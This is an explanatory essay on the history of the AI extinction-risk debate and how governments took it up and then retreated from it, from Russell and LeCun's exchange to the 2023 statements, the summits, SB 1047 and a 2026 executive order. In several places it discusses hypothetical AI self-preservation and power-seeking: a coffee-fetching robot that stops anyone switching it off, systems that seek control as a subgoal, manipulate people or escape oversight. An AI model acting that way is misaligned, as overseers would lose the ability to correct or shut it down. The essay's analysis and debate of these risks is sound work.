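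The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that they usually are. Herbert Simon's forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s overestimated what machines would soon do. A more telling example comes from AI research itself. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system didn't understand what it saw. He may have been right about that, but his forecast was about when machines would be able to describe images.

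Russell gave a less dramatic and probably stronger reply to the claim that early work is useless. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes his comparison with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as one of the main problems of their field, rather than leaving it to a separate group of ethicists or waiting until the reactor works.

LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, had an objection that did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive. He argued that people want to dominate one another because evolution shaped them as competitive social animals. A machine has no such history, and intelligence alone doesn't produce the urge, so somebody would have to build it in. This is a fair answer to films about vengeful robots, but in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, Russell argued that a machine could resist being switched off without any survival instinct or ambition.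 He gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch it off and it can prevent that, preventing it is part of the best plan for fetching the coffee. LeCun answered that engineers clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it that goal without safeguards.

By this point Russell and LeCun were disagreeing about whether engineers could make AI systems safe. Russell's example proves that a machine doesn't need a drive to dominate to be dangerous, but it describes an idealised machine that pursues one goal perfectly, and nobody had shown that real systems would behave like that. LeCun's answer assumes that engineers can specify good goals and safeguards, which is harder when a system's aims come out of its training.

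Other critics thought that talk of superintelligence was already doing harm. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in The New York Times in 2016 that it distracted people from discrimination by systems already in use, such as those in policing. She observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, who had less to fear from biased software. Her examples had real victims, unlike superintelligence. But they don't bear on whether the longer-term danger exists, and her argument also assumes that attention to one problem takes attention away from the other. Bostrom accepted a version of that assumption but feared the reverse, that privacy, jobs and driverless cars would "swallow up" the concern for the longer term. The 2015 research agenda was an attempt to avoid choosing between the two, since a method for checking what a system will do is useful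 against both kinds of failure.

Some of the resistance was directed at the believers more than at their arguments. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft told Khatchadourian that the debate was "really about religion", and in 2009 Horvitz had compared the singularity to the Rapture. The resemblance to religion may explain why some people found the idea attractive, but it isn't evidence about whether the coffee robot would disable its off switch.

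### Pride, careers and Bengio's change of mind

Few researchers looked for answers like these to the objections. David Krueger, who joined the field to catch the rise of deep learning, had assumed that researchers had good grounds for their lack of concern. After ten years among them, he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment for New Scientist, he argues that after several cycles of hype most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. He adds that researchers took outsiders who raised the question to be ignorant, although the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

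In a later memoir Krueger adds that deep learning had been the underdog for years and was finally winning. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the danger, and Krueger suspects they did not want to spoil the success by asking whether it was dangerous. Russell's standing gave the worry less credibility than an outsider would expect, because Krueger's colleagues dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that machine learning had displaced.

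By about 2016, Krueger recalls, mockery had mostly given way to politeness. He would tell a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and the stranger would say "That's cool" and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs it would be rude to discuss. Krueger says Bengio went fairly quickly from regarding the worry as something like nonsense to calling it a valid concern that a few people should study, though not an urgent one. Bengio and Hinton did not start warning about the risk themselves until 2023.

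This is one participant's account, written years later by someone who thinks events have proved him right, and he can only guess at other people's motives. His own history also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that his colleagues sincerely thought human-level AI was far away. Before 2012 Krueger himself did not expect it in his lifetime, even though he knew the arguments about danger. Social pressure probably mattered later, by making it easy to keep an old estimate after the evidence had begun to change.

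Researchers found the subject easier to accept once it looked like ordinary engineering. In 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed problems such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. A leading machine-learning conference held its first safety workshop around the same time. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI, which had once operated out of a few apartments in Berkeley, about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Philanthropic funding kept growing until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was another large donor, collapsed in late 2022. By then a young researcher could make a career of AI safety, though most of the field still worked on other things.

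### How little reached governments

By the end of 2015 Bostrom had spoken at the United Nations and before a presidential commission in Washington. But governments mostly took their advice from mainstream AI researchers, who were still sceptical. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes the Stanford study that succeeded the AAAI panel. That study's first report, in September 2016, found no cause to regard AI as an imminent threat to humankind.

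The White House took much the same line a month later. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged the fear of superintelligence but concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. It argued that the government should do nearly the same things in the near term whether or not the fear was justified: address existing problems of safety, security and privacy, and fund research. This is a respectable argument for a government that expects decades of warning, but it leaves out measures that make sense only if the danger is real, such as preparing to restrict the most capable systems.

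In an interview with Wired that autumn, President Obama imagined a program whose only task was to work out how to launch nuclear missiles. But he had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry instead about hostile people breaking into computer systems.

In Europe, the worry briefly appeared in an official text and then faded. A draft report on robotics for the European Parliament warned in May 2016 that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and might threaten humanity's control of its own destiny, and even its survival. The resolution that members adopted in February 2017 kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 classified systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and included no rules for general-purpose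 models.

Britain was a partial exception. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said the government took seriously the long-term risk of an artificial general intelligence whose aims did not match human ones. The strategy was mainly about growth and investment, and gave this risk a sentence or so.

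## What made governments take extinction risk seriously in 2023?

In November 2022 the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict text. By January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023), and in February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. Officials and editors could now judge how capable AI had become by asking a chatbot questions themselves, instead of having to read research papers or trust somebody who did.

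ChatGPT surprised researchers too. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two was impressed by how well it had mastered language. He then saw clear progress in reasoning with GPT-4, a stronger model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. As far as he could tell, this progress came mostly from more computing power and training rather than any new principle. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

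Bengio had accepted the argument about losing control of AI, at least intellectually, after reading Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. The main change in 2023 was his estimate of how much time was left.

### The pause letter and the people who signed it

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter asking for research. Its 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter was dated 22 March and became public about a week later. No major laboratory paused, but reporters could now ask executives and politicians whether they supported a pause, which was easier than asking them to take a side on a general worry.

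Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, most of them early signers, to find out whether the signers expected a catastrophe. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT. A large majority did not foresee the letter's apocalyptic scenario, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. One signer, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another had not read the whole letter.

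They signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse for being careful while their competitors rushed. Many were more worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. The sample is small and leans towards MIT, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Still, the replies show that some people signed without expecting extinction.

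The list also leaves out some of the most worried people. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and Hinton did not sign because he still worked for Google. A petition with a specific demand is better evidence of what its signers want than of what they believe. The number of signatures is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec give more than 50,000 within two months, while the institute's website later showed 31,810. The organisers admitted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that some early names were false.

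Yudkowsky explained in TIME on 29 March why he had refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, including those run by armies, and thought countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The six-month pause looked moderate by comparison. When a reporter read from the article at a White House briefing the next day, people in the room laughed.

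### Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement

On 1 May The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had already warned about AI, but the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) observed that warnings from insiders attracted particular attention. Hinton had no secret to reveal, and he said that Google had acted responsibly. People took his warning seriously because he had worked on neural networks for half a century and now partly regretted it. He also gave his age, 75, as one reason for leaving.

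Hinton's new argument was about how machines learn. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports a talk he gave two days later:

1. Many copies of one model can run on different computers, and whatever one copy learns, the others can know at once. People have to teach each other slowly.
2. Digital systems can therefore absorb far more than any person, and may become much more intelligent.
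3. Sooner or later someone will let such systems choose their own subgoals.
4. Getting more control helps with almost any goal, so they will seek it.

The fourth step is close to Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals. The first step changed Hinton's mind, because he had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. It explains how a machine could come to know more than people, but it doesn't show that the machine would pursue its own goals, so he also needed the third step. Hinton had no solution, and he thought it naive to expect companies and countries to stop.

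Krueger, then at Cambridge, proposed a one-sentence statement, which more people could accept than a long letter. The Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). These three rivals could all sign because the statement committed them to nothing, whereas none could safely have paused without trusting the other two.

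The Center for AI Safety also lists as signatories Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel that was sceptical about loss of control. Their signatures are better evidence of changed minds than most, because their panel's conclusions are on record. The White House press secretary who had been asked about Yudkowsky's article now said that the country must mitigate AI's risks before it can seize its opportunities.

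### Marketing, or a misplaced priority?

Critics suspected the companies' motives from the first day. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who speculated that the campaign was linked to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had once asked for rules and was then included when legislators wrote them. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that apocalyptic talk served Altman's marketing by making his product sound powerful enough to end the world. Altman's conduct gave the critics some support. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that he called for regulation in Washington but threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's proposed rules, before partly retreating.

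Bengio replied in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that more than 100 professors had signed the statement, and he agreed that new rules must not concentrate power further in a few companies. The organisers also approached Hinton and a few other prominent experts before the text reached the major laboratories, which makes marketing a less likely motive. Marketing might explain why Altman signed, but it does not explain why Hinton signed just after leaving the industry, or why Meta's leaders did not sign even though they too had an AI business to promote.

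Other critics accepted that the signers were sincere but disputed their priorities. In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conceded that a rogue AI could cause human extinction but thought it extremely unlikely. They argued that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so they reasoned that it would have no reason to remove them until machines ran the whole economy, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then. They compared worry about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable. They also warned that the subject would distract from present harms, a charge that Bengio rejected.

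This argument relies on people noticing each stage and being willing to stop there. Manipulation, which worried Hinton, could prevent that, because a system that can't take an action itself may persuade someone else to take it. The essay's answer was to train people to resist manipulation, as companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

The comparison with Pascal fits only if the probability is tiny, and Bengio did not think it was. He invited readers to estimate four probabilities: that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford (A); that someone will then order it to do something catastrophic (B); that someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C); and that existing defences will hold (D). The risk is roughly

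A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D).

Answering 50 percent to all four questions gives a risk of about 19 percent, while answering 10 percent to the first three and 90 percent to the last gives 0.2 percent. Bengio's formula doesn't determine which answers are right, but it shows that people can take the danger seriously without appealing to an infinite loss. Three of the four critics worked at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, so close colleagues who knew the same technology reached opposite conclusions.

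### How the concern entered government

Britain's government changed its tone within eight weeks. On 29 March it published a white paper that promised light regulation. On 24 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Their joint statement, published in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), included "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported that Sunak had not publicly acknowledged such a threat before. The meeting took place six days before the one-sentence statement was released, so that statement cannot have been what first persuaded him. The company heads had direct access to him, and in June he announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety.

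American senators were slower to take up the subject. When Altman testified on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old sentence of his about superhuman machines threatening humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, concentrated on elections and companies' liability, according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign of sweeping new rules. In July the same subcommittee heard from Bengio, Russell and Amodei. By then, seven companies had promised the White House to let outsiders test their systems before release.

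On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Seconds later she praised the American companies' voluntary promises. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that her remarks came about because executives had successfully used a distant threat to distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes, and to present themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

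Voluntary promises suited the companies, but Kayser-Bril infers the strategy from who benefited, without direct evidence. European law also moved against the companies' interests that December, when negotiators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, including a requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce systemic risks.

The strongest American measure was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. One of Biden's aides said the President's worries had grown after he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. The order used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report their training plans for their most powerful models, how they protected those models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Companies had to report on any model whose training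 took more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³.

Biden's order classed a model as dangerous if it could help with biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight". The order thus brought loss of control into American regulation as one security problem among several, but did not mention extinction. Other parts dealt with privacy, civil rights, workers and visas. Companies had to report their test results, but the order set no standard that a model had to pass and gave officials no power to block a release.

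### Bletchley, the safety institutes and Seoul

Sunak's summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, signed a declaration. They recognised "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and mentioned problems of control. The declaration was not binding and did not mention extinction. A week earlier, Sunak had said that humanity might lose control of AI completely in the most extreme cases, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it.

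The governments at Bletchley had different dangers in mind. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. The declaration's broad wording let the United States sign alongside governments with different worries.

The new public bodies whose staff could examine models themselves proved more durable than the declaration. Britain turned a task force with £100 million of initial funding into the first AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own, inside the federal standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024. At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, without China, had agreed with leading companies that state experts should test new models before release. The British institute had no legal power to demand access, so it relied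 on the companies to honour the agreement.

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to define the threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. This went further than anything the companies had signed in 2023, but each company would set its own threshold and judge for itself whether a model had crossed it. The companies were to publish their plans by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025.

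## Why did official concern fall back in 2024 and 2025?

The governments that met in Paris in February 2025 issued a statement that did not warn of catastrophe, and they did not cite evidence that the danger had shrunk to explain the omission. Since the Bletchley summit in November 2023, OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him, California's governor had vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, Donald Trump had won the American election, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a surprisingly good model. These events had little to do with one another. Many accounts of the decline begin before Bletchley, with the exposure of fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022.

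### Two scandals

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them had come to see AI risk as one of the world's most important problems. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was among the movement's largest donors. In 2022 his Future Fund committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other causes. FTX went bankrupt that November. A year later a New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy over the loss of billions of dollars of customers' money, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

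Bankman-Fried's trial had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, but critics inferred that a philosophy of maximising good consequences had encouraged him to steal, and that the fear of AI came from the same kind of reasoning. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, gave some support to the first inference when she testified that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted his utilitarian outlook. The second inference is much weaker, because Wiener and Hinton came to worry about AI without any help from effective altruists.

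The collapse of FTX cost the field money and reputation, but large surveys did not show a fall in concern among AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI was 5 percent in 2022, before the collapse, and again in late 2023. Official concern rose steeply between the two surveys, and governments were meeting at the Bletchley summit on the day a jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

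Two weeks later, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

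Two of those directors had links to effective altruism, so many investors and commentators concluded that people afraid of AI had nearly destroyed a successful company to slow AI development. The evidence for this is thin. A law firm hired by OpenAI to review the affair attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dispute did involve safety, as part of the question of whether Altman had been honest with the board.

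No survey shows that the crisis made experts or officials less worried, and governments obtained the Seoul promises six months later. The crisis did show that a board with the legal power to restrain an AI company could not use that power when the company's staff and main investor opposed it. It also gave opponents of regulation a story about reckless "doomers" to use when a serious bill appeared.

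### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million. Unlike the order, it would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

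AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Another clause comes close to putting loss of control into legal language. It covers a model that acts with limited human oversight and does damage on the same scale, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also includes comparable harms.

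Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general could have sued. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes how legislators softened the bill as it advanced, dropping criminal penalties for perjury and replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care".

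The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024). Wiener later said he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is" between AI safety experts and venture capitalists. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms, told him the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued that nobody would build on an openly released model if its original developer had to be able to switch it off.

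The bill's final version applied the shutdown duty only to models that the developer still controlled, which answered much of Li's objection. But developers also had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause critical harm. This was difficult for companies such as Meta, which let anyone download their models and could not recall the copies.

OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to the state's role. It argued that the federal government should handle weapons of mass destruction because it had the experts and was already acting, pointing to Biden's order and the new US AI Safety Institute. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to write into law and preferred to address demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, told KQED that the bill was "as well-intentioned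 as it is ill-informed".

Bengio and Hinton supported the California bill, which Bengio called "a bare minimum". Anthropic gave measured support after securing amendments, saying that AI might have the potential for serious misuse in as little as one to three years. Elon Musk was also cautiously in favour, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Google and Meta joined OpenAI in opposing it. Executives who had signed the extinction statement now had companies on opposite sides of a proposal to require action on the risk.

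California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2024), vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that rules based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky.

The first objection implies that the bill covered too little, and the second that it covered too much. The two are consistent if the danger depends mainly on how people use a model. That view is reasonable for software that screens job applicants. It is less convincing for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because the developer does not choose that use.

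Although the veto was a defeat for policy, it is poor evidence that belief in AI risk had fallen. Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem. Like OpenAI, he pointed to the work of the federal safety institute. Within four months a new President had revoked Biden's order, and within nine months the institute had a different name and purpose.

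### A new President and a Chinese model

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the preamble, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but did not discuss AI.

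Three days later Trump signed a separate order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and required officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way. Both orders changed policy quickly, but neither contains an argument that AI had turned out to be safe, so they are stronger evidence of a change in the party in power than of a reassessment of the risk.

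On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at reasoning. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter and co-founder of the venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

R1 strengthened the argument that slowing down was too risky for America. It also supported Newsom's complaint about thresholds, because DeepSeek had used far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations and SB 1047 would not have covered its model. But R1 was also a reason to worry about misuse, since it was cheap and capable and nobody could withdraw it. Officials could have taken it as a reason for either stricter controls or faster development, and most of those in Washington were already inclined towards faster development.

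### What the Paris text left out

France's position on AI regulation had begun to change before Trump's election. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces the change to late 2023, when France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding European rules for general-purpose models, which France had proposed about 18 months earlier. During those 18 months, the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros. One of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the costs of complying with the AI Act could kill the company.

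President Emmanuel Macron called his meeting the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that he invited more than 1,000 people, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100, and that he announced over €109 billion of investment in French AI. Experts still discussed loss of control at side events, where Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report, but leaders largely avoided the topic on the main stage.

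Vice President JD Vance was the most direct, telling the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that restricting AI would unfairly protect established companies and paralyse a promising technology. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025), but most headlines omitted this.

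The change is clearest when comparing the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) with the final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signatories.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Not mentioned |
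| Cyberattacks and biotechnology | Areas of special concern | Not mentioned |
| Risks singled out for further work | Those of the most capable models | "Information integrity" |
| Main priorities | Shared evidence on risk, and policies to match | Wider access, innovation, jobs, sustainability and cooperation |

The Paris signatories praised the earlier summits and asked for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy". Of the 29 Bletchley signatories, counting the European Union, 23 also signed in Paris, including China. They are unlikely to have all changed their minds within fifteen months. The hosts wanted different things, and the signatories signed the text each host presented.

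Britain and the United States refused to sign the international AI declaration. The Law Gazette noted that the Americans gave no official reason, but CSIS reported that they disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, by contrast, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

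The British refusal appeared to be a protest that the text took danger too lightly, but some observers doubted this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint anything in the text that the government opposed. A trade association welcomed the chance to stay close to the United States, though Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

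### New names and a statement on prosperity

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's leaders said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kraus fairly counts as a retreat from the government's 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation. But the institute kept working on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so the change made little difference to its work on AI risk in the narrow sense.

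The United States went further in June 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept a role in testing models for dangers to national security, but it also took on the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

That month the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in Canada and issued a statement on AI and prosperity. Kraus found that the word "safety" did not appear in it. The leaders worried about strain on power grids and about people and firms missing out on the technology. Two years earlier, the G7 had asked developers, in a code of conduct, to test whether their models could copy themselves.

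Kraus attributes the wider retreat to Trump's influence, rivalry with China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. France's behaviour in 2023 shows that Trump cannot be the whole explanation. The retreat was also only partial, as government institutes kept testing models together and California passed a narrower successor to SB 1047 in September 2025.

### GPT-5, a bestseller and a call for a ban

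Altman had encouraged people to expect a great leap from GPT-5, but many users found it only a modest improvement when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. Two days later, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no company's models were pulling far ahead of the others towards superintelligence.

A launch can disappoint because expectations were too high, even if progress is steady. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, succeeding about half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's best model that spring was about an hour and a half, so the improvement was roughly in line with the trend of the previous few years. As in the 1970s, people doubted the warnings as well as the promises after a forecast failed. But Bengio's estimate that human-level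 AI was 5 to 20 years away did not depend on what OpenAI released that summer.

In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that a trained AI may end up with aims that resemble the intended ones only while it is weak. Their analogy is that evolution "trained" people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no calories. If such an AI became superintelligent, they argue, it would use the world's resources for its own aims, and people would not survive.

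Reviewers of the book were divided, mainly over whether engineers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems. Critics think they can, as they do with other technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on a system too weak to escape cannot show how it will behave once it can escape, and that people will get no second attempt. Their argument is a serious reason to think ordinary trial and error may fail, but it does not establish the near certainty expressed in the book's title.

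The Future of Life Institute followed in October with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one, which would have stopped their own work. Researchers and public figures were clearly still willing to warn about AI after governments had changed their language.

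### Was the retreat sound?

Business groups welcomed Vance's change of emphasis. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce called it "much-needed", and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting European caution. Some people with very different politics also welcomed the change. In their essay *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green were glad to see less talk of existential threats, though they considered the summit a missed opportunity.

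The better arguments for the retreat concern timing. Companies had released models well beyond GPT-4, where the 2023 letter had asked them to pause, and no catastrophe had followed. DeepSeek had shown how quickly a threshold based on computing power could go out of date. Kraus, who regards the retreat as a dangerous gamble, concedes that requiring one round of tests before release would make little sense for models that keep learning afterwards. Rules also do harm if they delay better medicine or safer cars.

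These are good reasons for governments to write different rules, or to write them later, but not to stop naming the danger or preparing for it. The absence of a catastrophe was also weak evidence against the warnings, since most of those made in 2023 were about more capable systems than anyone had yet built. Some warnings about nearer-term risks were holding up. In 2024 Anthropic predicted serious misuse risks within one to three years, and by May 2025 it had tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

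Kraus mainly objects that international agreements take years to prepare. AI had no equivalent of the body that inspects nuclear sites, and governments had no reliable way to check whether a rival was keeping a promise. If governments waited for clear evidence of danger, they might have to create both during a crisis. One can accept this argument without believing that catastrophe is likely, provided that preparation is slow and fairly cheap, which is truer of research on verification than of a ban on large models.

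In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Peter Wildeford agreed with Vance about excessive regulation and was glad that Britain and America had not signed the Paris text, because it ignored the risks he considered most serious. He disputed Vance's claim that safety rules mainly served large technology companies, which were lobbying hard against such rules. Wildeford, a forecaster, noted that the consensus on AI had been different in each of the previous few years, and in February 2025 he predicted that it would be different again in 2026.

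## What brought the alarm back in 2026?

The American government had done more than most to drop the subject of AI risk in 2025, but by June 2026 it had returned to part of it. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that invited developers to voluntarily let officials examine advanced models before release. The order asked for a month's access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

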